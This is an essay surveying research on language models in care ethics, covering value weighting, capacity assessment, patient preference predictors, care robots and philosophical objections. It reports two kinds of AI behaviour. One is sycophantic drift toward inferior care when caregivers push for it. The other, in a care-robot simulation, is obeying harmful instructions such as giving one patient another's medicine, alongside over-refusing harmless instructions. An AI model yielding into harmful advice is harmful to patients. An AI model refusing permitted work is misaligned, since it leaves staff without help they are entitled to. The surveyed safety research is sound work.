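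In the refusal case, the deciding detail might be a note in the record that the patient's doctor has agreed she can skip the drug. A model could miss the note, or mention it but suggest that the patient must have misunderstood the doctor. A nurse would find the second error harder to catch, because the answer shows that the model considered the note.

The best figures for more recent models come from Chandak and colleagues, who rewrote the sentences about values in their cases and gave the cases to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they repeated a case unchanged, about 3 per cent of answers differed from the model's usual one. The figure stayed below 9 per cent when they changed the wording but kept the meaning, and rose to 23 per cent when they reversed the meaning, for example by having a patient prefer the other treatment.

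The models were therefore responding to meaning as well as wording, but they kept their original recommendation in 77 per cent of trials after a reversal. This may often have been right, since a patient's wish is one consideration among several and some of the reversed sentences concerned other values. The doctors in the study did not answer the reversed cases, so we can't tell how often they would have changed their minds. A hospital should find this out before it uses a model to advise on refusals, where the patient's wishes are supposed to matter a great deal.

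### Which principles the models favour

Chandak and colleagues wrote their 50 cases so that a doctor could reasonably choose either option. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and her parents want intensive care to continue while several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The researchers marked whether each option promotes, violates or leaves untouched each of the four principles, scoring these as 1, −1 and 0. They then looked for the four weights that best explained a model's choices:

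log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ (weight of principle × difference between the options' scores)

Finally, the researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Autonomy had a share of 43.7 per cent for a panel of 25 American doctors taken together and 6.1 per cent for GPT-5.2. In July 2026 they repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 12.0 per cent for autonomy and 68.7 per cent for beneficence.

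The choices were less lopsided than these shares make them look. Suppose one option promotes the patient's good and violates her autonomy, the other does the reverse, and both are neutral on the remaining principles. With the paper's conversion factor of 0.262, GPT-5.6 Sol's weights for beneficence and autonomy differ by 0.262 × ln(68.7/12.0), or about 0.46. The options differ by 2 points on each principle, so the log-odds of choosing the first are about 0.91. GPT-5.6 Sol would favour the patient's good over her wishes in about 71 per cent of such cases. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives 78 per cent.

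Most models fell within the range of the individual doctors. Four of the original 12, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, were further from the pooled panel than 95 per cent of the doctors, and all four gave autonomy a low share. GPT-5.6 Sol was just inside that limit. The exact shares are uncertain, however, because doctors who independently marked the cases agreed with one another only 59 per cent of the time. With these new marks, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, although the models' ranking by distance from the panel changed little.

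The models were also much more consistent than the doctors. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70 per cent of the doctors. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 82 per cent of cases, and was no less consistent where the doctors were split. A patient who wants a second opinion may therefore get different advice from another doctor, but will usually get the same advice by asking the same chatbot again.

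On average, the models' explanations mentioned 86 per cent of the principles on each side before recommending an option. A nurse who reads such a balanced discussion could easily think the decision was close, even though the model would have reached it every time. The explanations look like progress since *PrinciplismQA* (2025), which found that most models gave technically correct information without bringing out the conflict of principles, but the two studies used different cases and measures.

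Different models give different advice. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, October 2026) reports on five models that answered yes or no to 60 dilemmas. On average, any two models agreed 79 per cent of the time. The models mostly rated their own confidence as high, with medians between 0.75 and 0.95. The researchers set no correct answers, so the study cannot show which model was right when two disagreed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the stronger models tested, already have successors. The typical scenario was only 18 words long and left out nearly everything a nurse would know about the patient.

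Language models also have difficulty with local rules. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports a test of eight models on 986 questions about Chinese regulations on reproduction. All eight were poor at citing the relevant rules and at expressing empathy, and the researchers judged them unsafe for independent use in counselling patients. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, both now superseded.

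### Giving the model a code of ethics

A hospital can rarely retrain a language model but can give one standing instructions. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions change the answers. They gave 400 clinical dilemmas to ten open models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, either with no code of ethics or with one of three: the American Medical Association's principles, guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) on AI for health, or a short safety prompt built around "first, do no harm". The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on 12 criteria, three for each of the four principles of medical ethics.

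Beneficence scores were already near the maximum and hardly changed. The average autonomy score rose from 1.64 to 1.73 with the WHO text but fell to 1.58 with the safety prompt, which lowered it for eight of the ten models. Telling a model to "do no harm" may make it slightly less respectful of a patient who refuses her tablets, though a hospital might expect this to be the safest instruction it could give.

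The WHO text gave the best overall score for eight of the ten models. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, it cut the overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. Yang and colleagues therefore propose choosing a code separately for each model. A hospital would rule out any code that lowers the score for any principle by more than 0.1, then pick the remaining code that scores highest on the principle the hospital cares about most. For Llama-3-8B, this leaves the American Medical Association's principles or no code.

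This is a sensible precaution, but the scores measure how well an answer discusses the principles. A model can earn a point for mentioning vulnerable groups without giving better advice about the patient. The WHO text stresses autonomy and fair access, so some of the improvement may come from models repeating the text they had just been given.

### Relatives who want something else

The person typing to a language model is often not the patient. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested what happens when a caregiver asks for worse care than the patient needs. They used clinical guidelines to write 450 cases, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. Each case had a recommended action and an inferior one. The model being tested played a doctor or vet, and another language model played the patient's son or daughter,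 parent or owner.

The caregiver's messages came in 13 versions, all with the same medical facts. In the neutral version, the caregiver only asked what to do. In two others, the caregiver asked for either the inferior action or the recommended one. In the remaining ten, the caregiver stressed what was practical, appealed to values, sought approval, claimed to know the patient best, or expressed fear and guilt, each with and without a request for the inferior action. Each conversation lasted up to five replies and ended early if a judging program classified the advice as inappropriate.

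The table gives the share of cases in which a model first gave appropriate advice to a neutral question, and how many of those cases went wrong within five replies:

| Model | Appropriate at first | Went wrong, neutral caregiver | Went wrong, caregiver wanted inferior care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
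| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had gone wrong in 7.1 per cent of cases after one reply to a caregiver who wanted inferior care, and in 42.0 per cent after two. A test that stopped at the first answer would have missed most of these failures. In one conversation about a baby who was spitting up milk, Claude offered an unnecessary acid-reducing drug while still explaining why the drug was a bad idea. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, often went wrong just because the conversation continued.

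The caregiver's style made little difference unless the caregiver also asked for inferior care. When they did, errors were most common if they also said that the recommended care was hard to manage. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 65.2 per cent of these cases. Some of these caregivers may have had a valid concern, because a treatment that a family cannot carry out does not help the patient. But a good adviser would look for a workable way to give proper care before accepting an inferior option.

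The true effect may be smaller than the one in the table. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about older adults and children. In the part of this sample that allowed a direct comparison, a request for inferior care raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points according to the judging program, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees. The simulated caregivers were also unusually persistent. Even a rise of 17 points would be serious, because the program rated most of the failures as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

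Mishra and colleagues then compared requests from relatives with requests from patients, using 112 cases in which an older person could plausibly have asked for advice themselves. A request for the inferior action raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from the patient's adult child. The difference could easily be due to chance.

These requests are very different ethically. If the woman who refuses her tablets is clear-headed, an adviser that explains the risk and then accepts her decision may be respecting her autonomy, although the study could count this as a failure. If her daughter wants the tablets stopped because the evening round is inconvenient, accepting that request leaves the patient without a drug she may want. In conversations with relatives who wanted inferior care, the models seldom asked about the patient's own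 wishes or advised checking them. They did so in 12.6 per cent of the replies that went wrong and 17.5 per cent of the final replies in conversations that stayed sound.

An instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases that combined a communication style with a request for inferior care, it cut failures from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These were recent models, so the problem still affected newer systems in the summer of 2026. There seem to be no published results yet for the flagship models released that September.

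### Facts that a written case supplies

A model that agrees with ethicists or doctors on written cases has shown that it can judge facts someone else has collected. Chandak and colleagues state the patient's or family's wishes in every case, leave out any obvious third option and make the decision hard to postpone. They need these restrictions to compare answers fairly, but each one removes something a nurse would do, such as ask why the patient is refusing, call the doctor or come back later.

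The doctors who reviewed the draft cases rejected 60 of 110, often because the answer depended mainly on medical evidence or because the patient's capacity to decide settled the matter. These are reasonable grounds for dropping a case from a test of values. On a ward, though, a patient's refusal to take tablets may well be a case of this kind, and the hard part is finding that out. A nurse who learns that the tablets belong to the patient in the next bed has much less left to weigh.

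The same model could do well on the written dilemma and badly at the bedside. If the summary it receives omits the doctor's permission to skip the drug, the model may write an excellent argument for pressing the patient to take it.

### Language models in charge of a robot

Some researchers have let a language model decide what a care robot does. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models in a simulation, without a physical robot. The simulated room contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. Each model could reply in words or choose from 11 robot skills, such as moving to a place or picking something up.

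The researchers gave each model 270 harmful instructions of nine kinds. One was for the robot to give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B, and another was for it to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles. The average violation rate was 54.4 per cent, with individual models ranging from 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. Claude models averaged 13.5 per cent, Gemini 28.0, GPT 36.9 and Llama 80.7.

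Commercial models that run on their makers' computers had a median violation rate of 23.7 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for open models. Privacy rules may still lead hospitals to choose open models, which keep patient data on site. Extra medical training lowered the violation rate in only seven of 14 pairs of models.

A model could avoid every violation by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also tested harmless versions of the instructions. The models refused 11.9 per cent of these on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, from one of the safest families, refused 33.5 per cent. A reminder to behave responsibly only reduced the violation rate of the 17 worst models from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3 per cent of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0 per cent, which would make a robot running it useless on a ward.

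All these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones tended to do better, so today's best would probably score lower on violations. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models perform worse than they would in actual use.

Some of the instructions are harmful only in context. One is to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine immediately. A doctor might have good reason to order this, but a visitor should not give such an order, and nothing in the instruction identifies the speaker. The models broke the rules more often on instructions like this than on those that plainly involved theft or destruction. A robot that could not tell a doctor's voice from a visitor's would have to obey both or refuse both.

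Language models are better than keyword programs at working out what people mean. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot that carried out 84 of 90 spoken requests, compared with 44 for a program that listened for keywords. The robot interpreted "I'm thirsty" as a request for a drink, while the keyword program failed every time. The test used only nine different requests, repeated ten times each, and counted a trial as a success if the robot did what the speaker wanted. For a patient whose ALS has weakened her swallowing, an ordinary glass of water could be dangerous, so the robot would have to check her record before bringing one.

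*MEMOR-E* (2026) describes a language-model robot for people with Alzheimer's disease that is designed to avoid such risks by taking only reversible actions. It moves around and offers help through a touchscreen. It does not handle objects or dispense medicines, so it cannot hand someone the wrong tablets, though a mistaken answer can still upset or mislead them.

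## Deciding for a patient who may lack capacity

Staff normally have to accept a refusal from a patient who has decisional capacity. If she lacks it, someone else has to decide for her, so staff must first find out whether she has it.

### Four abilities

Doctors find out mainly by talking to her. The most widely used formal method is an interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. According to *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a 2025 review, it takes 15 to 20 minutes and needs a trained examiner, who tells the patient about her condition and the possible treatments and then asks questions about them. The questions cover four abilities. For a patient refusing an epilepsy drug, they come down to this:

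- *Understanding* means grasping the facts. She can explain in her own words that the drug prevents seizures and that skipping it makes one more likely.
- *Appreciation* means seeing that the facts apply to her. A patient may know all about epilepsy and still insist, against clear evidence, that she has never had it.
- *Reasoning* means comparing the options in the light of what she wants. "It makes me so drowsy that I'd rather take the risk" is reasoning, even if the nurse would choose differently.
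- *Communicating a choice* means making a decision known and keeping to it long enough for staff to act on it. Someone with ALS may do this with her eyes.

A patient can have all four abilities and still make a decision that everyone on the ward thinks is wrong. English law, for example, presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise choice alone does not show that the adult lacks it.

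A talking robot could probably ask the questions, since researchers in Germany interviewed patients by telephone for *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (2026). Scoring the answers is harder. The MacCAT-T relies heavily on verbal recall, and *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* warns that this may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. A program that scored a transcript could easily mistake a poor memory for poor understanding. The version of the interview for research volunteers lets them look at the information on cards, and a robot could show it on a screen.

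Doctors have no fixed standard for judging capacity that a robot could be measured against. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (October 2026) notes that there is no standard procedure for judging whether someone with Alzheimer's disease can consent to treatment. The treating doctor decides, and doctors can differ widely in what they count as capacity.

### One decision at one time

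Capacity is specific to a particular decision. A patient may be able to refuse a vitamin tablet but not to compare two kinds of brain surgery. *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized*, a paper about research on long-term hospital patients with schizophrenia, distinguishes capacity from competency, a general legal finding made by a judge.

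A judgment of capacity also applies to a particular time. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (2026) suggests that researchers avoid assessing people with dementia in the late afternoon or evening, when symptoms can worsen. A robot that tested a patient only on its evening round might record them as unable to make a decision that they could make the next morning.

For both reasons, a diagnosis in the record cannot establish whether a patient has capacity. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 2.8 per cent of healthy older people and 68 per cent of patients with learning disabilities lack capacity. A program that treated a learning disability as proof of incapacity would wrongly overrule about a third of those patients.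 It would also miss incapacity in a previously healthy 80-year-old who became delirious from an infection after her doctor last updated the file.

Sandlin and colleagues note that emergency departments typically begin a formal capacity assessment only when there is obvious cause for concern, such as a patient refusing recommended care. A confused patient who accepts whatever treatment she is offered may never be assessed. A robot that reported only refusals would make this worse, because no one would be checking the patients who agreed.

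### Machines that assess capacity

A recent test of language models concerned guardianship, which is a broader question than a single refusal. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, used the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to one hospital. A board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, had assessed each person and made a recommendation to the court. The researchers wrote an anonymous summary of each case without the recommendation, and gave it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together with the relevant law. (All three models now have successors.)

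Gemini did best, agreeing with the specialists in 86.3 per cent of cases. A program that recommended full guardianship for everybody would have agreed in 65.8 per cent. The models did worst on 27 people for whom the specialists had recommended a voluntary arrangement, which the law offers to those who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or serious illness. They got about 30 per cent of these cases right, and their usual mistake was to recommend full guardianship.

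Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to what the person could still decide. They may be right, but the summaries also never mentioned whether the person had asked for a guardian, so the models lacked the information to determine whether the voluntary arrangement was available. This omission explains only part of the error, because the models could still have chosen a legal adviser or no guardianship.

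Specialists had also already done much of the assessment. In the paper's sample case, the model's input includes a woman's difficulty following the interview and a psychiatrist's finding that her insight and judgement were impaired. A robot at the bedside would have to make these observations itself.

Sandlin and colleagues built a program to flag patients who may lack capacity without examining them. It uses what staff record when someone aged 65 or over arrives at an emergency department, including vital signs, the urgency of the case, whether the patient came by ambulance, and the main complaint, which a language model sorts into categories. Three clinicians read the records of 2,000 patients at a Boston hospital to provide test cases. They reached a unanimous verdict on only 708. For the other 1,292, the record contained too little information or the clinicians disagreed, which is good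 evidence that a machine usually can't judge capacity from a chart.

The researchers tested the program on 284 of the clear cases. It flagged 37 of the 134 patients who seemed to lack capacity and 7 of the 150 who seemed to have it. They had set it to flag few people so that it would rarely cast doubt on someone who could decide. In this test 84 per cent of its flags were right, partly because nearly half of the patients seemed to lack capacity. If only one patient in ten lacked capacity, the program would correctly flag about 28 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag about 42, so six flags in ten would be wrong.

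Even these figures probably overstate the program's accuracy, because the clinicians relied partly on the same information as the program, and nobody interviewed the patients for the study. Sandlin and colleagues intend a flag only to prompt a doctor to reassess the patient, so a false alarm should lead only to a short conversation.

A patient who understands her epilepsy drug may look the same as one who doesn't until someone asks them about it. Machines may therefore struggle to judge capacity from a patient's appearance, as some people hope they will. Pain, by contrast, often shows on a face. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* mentions a program that rated surgical patients' pain from their faces and gave exactly the right score in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 14.9 per cent for nurses.

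### Who decides instead

If the patient cannot decide, staff first look for an advance directive. If none fits the situation, a surrogate, usually a close relative or a legal representative, tries to choose as she would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgment. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, the decision is based on her best interests, meaning the option that does most for her overall well-being. In an acute emergency, the doctors treating her make that judgment themselves, according to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* The details differ between countries.

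*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that most people never write an advance directive, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. For example, a directive about ventilators does not help a nurse decide whether to give an epilepsy tablet. A surrogate then has to decide under emotional strain and often in a hurry, and some patients have no surrogate.

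A patient's current wishes still matter after she has lost capacity. If she turns away from the tablets each time, staff have a reason to try another form of the drug. If her fever is likely to pass by morning and the dose can safely wait, they should wait and ask her then.

### Two kinds of preference predictor

A preference predictor is a program meant to help with substituted judgment by estimating what treatment a patient who cannot speak for herself would choose. Annette Rid and David Wendler first formally proposed one in 2014, based on evidence that people's treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion.

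*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how a program could predict a patient's treatment preferences. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in imaginary situations. A statistical model would learn how the answers vary with the characteristics. Staff would then enter the details of a patient who can't decide, and the model would give the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

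One simple way to calculate this is logistic regression, which adds up a number for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting value for wanting resuscitation after a cardiac arrest is 0.8, that being over 85 subtracts 1.2 and that being widowed subtracts 0.3. The total for a widow of 88 is −0.7, and 1/(1 + e^0.7) gives a probability of 33 per cent. Staff who followed the prediction would not resuscitate her. Even if the estimate were accurate, about a third of such women would have wanted resuscitation.

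Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that learns from the individual, called the P4. It would be an ordinary language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on material from or about one patient, which shifts its predictions towards what that person would be likely to say. The material could include her emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaires and recorded interviews. A doctor or relative would then describe the situation and ask what she would want, and the model would generate an answer in words, possibly with reasons.

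*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a reason. The program might point to a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. Ideally, patients would choose in advance which material the program may use. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so that private letters never leave the building. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a prototype.

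### How often relatives and programs guess right

To measure how accurate surrogates are, researchers ask people who still have capacity what they would want in an imaginary situation, then ask their relatives to guess the answer. The figure usually cited is 68 per cent correct, from a 2006 review of such studies by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and Wendler.

Some papers give lower figures. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) states that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) makes the narrower claim that estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since a husband of forty years presumably knows more about the patient than a stranger appointed by a court.

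*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, reports the best test of a program so far. They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest. One model used only demographic details, a second added information that a health record would probably contain, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted a person's wishes better than that person's partner did.

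In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and asked it to predict others. A year later, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, the team did the same with choices between donor kidneys, some of which would work better but take longer to arrive.

| Program | Tested on | Decision | Correct |
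|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey models | 1,811 people | Resuscitation | up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, 2025 test | 50 synthetic patients | Cancer treatment | about 70% |
| GPT-4, shown one past choice | 605 synthetic patients | Donor kidney | 75.5% |
| GPT-4, shown three | 605 synthetic patients | Donor kidney | 78.2% |
| GPT-4, shown five | 605 synthetic patients | Donor kidney | 80.0% |

What the Swiss result shows depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a program that always predicted yes would be right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about them. The comparison with partners is more informative because both sets of predictions were about the same people.

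The kidney results look better, but they come from synthetic patients, whose choices a computer generated from a formula fitted to real patients' answers. Apart from some random variation, each synthetic patient weighs waiting time against kidney function in the same way throughout, so the model has a stable pattern to find. Real patients can misread a question or change their minds halfway through. Cheng and colleagues also compare their 2025 result with a caregiver accuracy of 50 per cent, a figure they did not measure.

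Earp and colleagues are encouraged by another experiment, in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes with about 85 per cent accuracy. People did not always give the same answers two weeks later, so this figure is the model's accuracy divided by the share of answers that people repeated. If they repeated 80 per cent, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the model predicted 68 per cent of answers correctly.

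None of these tests included anyone who had lost capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest following people who are close to losing it, and comparing predictions from older material with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, after they regain it. This would be a much better test, though the experience may have changed a recovered patient's views.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the idea first appeared.

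### Wishes that change with illness

A healthy person may say that she would rather die than live on a ventilator, then find, once she has ALS, that she wants to go on. Meier and colleagues point out that people who have never had a disability often underestimate how good life with one can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about the end of life stayed the same over time, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If that many changed their minds about a given decision, a program that knew their earlier choices perfectly would be right only about 70 per cent of the time.

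Defenders of predictors point out that advance directives and relatives' accounts can also be out of date. A directive may be ten years old, and a daughter may be remembering a conversation from before her mother fell ill. A predictor could be more current if it included material from recent weeks. But someone would have to keep adding that material, and a patient who is losing the use of her hands may write less just when her views are changing. For a disease like ALS, it would be better to ask her again at each stage while she can still answer.

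### What a record leaves out

A health record usually shows what a patient did more clearly than why. A patient might have stopped dialysis three years ago because nobody could drive her to the clinic. If her record shows only that she stopped, a program may predict that she would refuse dialysis in hospital, where she wouldn't need a lift. If a clerk has merged her file with someone else's, the prediction may also draw on that person's choices.

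Her own writing would supply some of the missing reasons, but it has gaps too. Critics of the P4 point out that people use social media to present themselves as they want to be seen. Earp and colleagues answer that people also do this in conversations about advance care, for instance by sounding more devoted to their family than they feel. They would let patients exclude their posts and rely on interviews instead.

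They also question whether a predictor needs to know the patient's reasons at all. If a grandfather has made it clear that he would refuse treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, his family can respect this without understanding why. But when his statement only nearly fits his situation, the reason matters a great deal, because a man who feared pain and a man who feared being a burden might want different things from a treatment that is painless but expensive.

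A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could generate reasons for its prediction, but the reasons a language model generates may have played no part in its answer. An old email from the patient is more useful than a fluent explanation from the model, because the family can read the email and judge whether the patient meant it.

### People who resemble her

Some critics object to the population version even if it is accurate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes the worry that correlations with race, age or income do not reflect a patient's own values, which should guide decisions about her. The 88-year-old widow may have spent her life disagreeing with other people of her age and background. Telling her family that two thirds of similar women would decline resuscitation treats her as typical of a group she might not identify with.

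A supporter could reply that the patient also has an interest in getting the treatment she would have chosen, and that a program's impersonal guess may serve that interest better than her nephew's guess. This argument is most convincing when she has no surrogate, because a doctor who knows even less about her would otherwise decide. It is weak when a daughter can describe what her mother cared about and the program has only her mother's age and marital status.

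Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, but the objection may still partly apply. Starke and Ralf Jox warned that a fine-tuned model could revert to the opinions most common in its original training text. It would then fail patients with unusual views, who most need a predictor of their own. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that depends on how engineers fine-tune the model. They may be right, but average accuracy would not show whether anyone had solved it. Developers should report separately how well the program predicts the preferences of people who disagree with the majority.

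### A prediction and a decision

A correct prediction that a patient would agree to a treatment does not count as her agreement. If she has capacity and refuses her tablets, it does not matter that a program gave a 90 per cent chance that she would take them. Predictors are therefore only for patients who lack capacity, and a hospital that used one without checking capacity first could use a prediction to overrule patients who can decide for themselves.

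Earp and colleagues do not want the P4 to decide alone either. In most cases it would inform a surrogate, who might feel less alone in the decision with some evidence of what the patient wanted. They originally argued that it need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. Nikola Biller-Andorno and other critics replied that a program used to challenge relatives' judgement or settle disputes between them should be clearly more accurate than they are. This seems right, because a family that is already arguing may treat a figure of 71 per cent as decisive. The Swiss models' scores are far too low to justify that.

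How much control people would give such a program is a separate question from its accuracy. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in four workshops train an AI agent to represent them in decisions about future care. The researchers compared the ways participants coped with the task and the features they asked for by how much independence each gave the agent and how much control each kept for people.

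Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, two of the P4's commentators, suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. If she read in the draft that she would probably refuse a ventilator, she could cross that out. Once she had approved the draft, staff would be following her own decision, so the program's accuracy would matter much less. It would still matter somewhat, because some people will sign a well-written draft without reading it closely.

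## Whether moral judgement in care can be encoded

Every program described so far is based on the assumption that engineers can put at least part of a nurse's moral judgement into a machine, as rules, weights or patterns learned from text. Some philosophers think this is impossible. Others argue that a machine could make the right choice every time and still give bad care, or that hospitals don't need machines with moral judgement.

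### Reasons that change sides

Particularists deny that people make moral decisions by applying principles to cases. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best known particularist, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. For example, a patient's trust in a robot is usually a reason for the robot to encourage her to take her tablets, because she will listen. But if the tablets belong to the woman in the next bed, the same trust is a reason not to encourage her.

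Applied to machines that follow principles, the argument goes:

1. A feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another.
2. A principle treats a feature in the same way wherever it occurs.
3. Therefore no finite set of principles gives the right answer in every case.
4. A machine can hold only a finite set of principles.
5. Therefore a machine that decides by principles will sometimes decide wrongly.

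The second premise is true only of very simple principles. Under a rule with an "unless" clause, the patient's trust can count in favour of encouragement when the tablets are hers and against it when they aren't. A defender of principles can also say that the real reason in both cases was whether the tablets would do her good, not her trust. Particularists reply that deeper reasons can also count for an act in one case and against it in another. A patient's wellbeing normally counts in favour of an act, but Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, points out that a care system should not help someone to feel better by offending or injuring other people.

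The argument therefore depends on whether all the exceptions to a rule can be listed. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, think they can't, because nobody can imagine every situation in advance and any criterion for overriding a rule is likely to produce new dilemmas. They describe a patient who is expecting guests at home when a fire breaks out in the kitchen. Should the robot put its owner first or treat everyone in the house equally? A clause about guests might settle that, but somebody would still have to decide what the robot does if one of the guests is a child.

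The Andersons answer that ethicists agree on many cases, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* they recommend keeping people in the loop where ethicists don't agree. This is sensible, but it doesn't refute particularism. Ethicists might agree about each of a hundred refusals even if no principle covers both those refusals and the next one.

Misselhorn has a better reply, which is that a machine working in one area needs principles only for that area, even if nobody can write principles for the whole of morality. In medication reminders, a limited number of things can vary. Staff on a ward could test how well a set of rules covers these variations by counting how often a new patient requires a new exception. If the count dropped close to zero over several years, particularism might still be true, but it would make little difference on that ward.

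Particularism also does not rule out machines that work without principles. Misselhorn describes a version of it in which people judge new cases by their resemblance to old ones, and a neural network can learn to do something similar from examples of human judgements. She doubts that such a network alone is suitable for care, because its behaviour is hard to predict or explain and it is hard to tell when it has learned enough. These are safety concerns that better testing might reduce.

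### Learning by taking part

A different argument starts from how people become good at moral decisions. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre held that some goods exist only within a shared activity, and that people learn to recognise them by joining in and accepting correction. Robson, who draws on MacIntyre, holds that moral skill comes from taking part in human relationships. As an argument against moral machines, this becomes:

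1. Moral skill comes only from taking part in human relationships.
2. A machine cannot take part in them.
3. Therefore a machine cannot have moral skill.

Coeckelbergh's chapter in van Rysewyk and Pontier helps explain the first premise. He distinguishes knowing that something is true, which people can learn from a textbook, from knowing how to do something, which takes practice. Nobody would trust a surgeon who had read everything about the human body but never worked on a patient. Following Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, he says that beginners need rules, whereas experts grasp a situation intuitively. Patricia Benner's research applies the same idea to nurses. Coeckelbergh thinks ethics is part of this practical skill, not a separate step after the nursing. If he is right, a separate program that checks a robot's actions against a list of norms is a poor model of how a good nurse works.

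One reply is that a machine may acquire a skill in a different way from people. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without studying human games. It could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess determine who has won, but there are no such rules for judging whether a conversation with an angry patient went well. That depends partly on how she responds and whether she trusts the staff the next day, so a machine would have to learn from people. It might still learn indirectly, from records of what nurses did and how patients reacted, and the first premise gives no reason why this could never be enough.

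The second premise is ambiguous. A robot can already take part in a relationship in the sense that it talks to a patient and adjusts its behaviour to the patient's response, but it cannot take part as someone who has been ill, felt ashamed or needed help. If the argument relies on this stronger sense, it applies to any machine that has not had such experiences, however capable.

Philosophers have long disputed whether such a machine could still count as a moral agent. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* describes two main camps. Proponents of the standard view ask whether robots have the features that make people moral agents, while functionalists ask whether robots can do what moral agents do. A functionalist would say that a machine has all the moral agency there is if it responds properly to moral reasons and improves when people criticise it. In reply, *Moral zombies* first questions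 whether engineers will ever build a machine that can do all of this. That doubt may be correct, but it is a prediction about engineering that could prove wrong.

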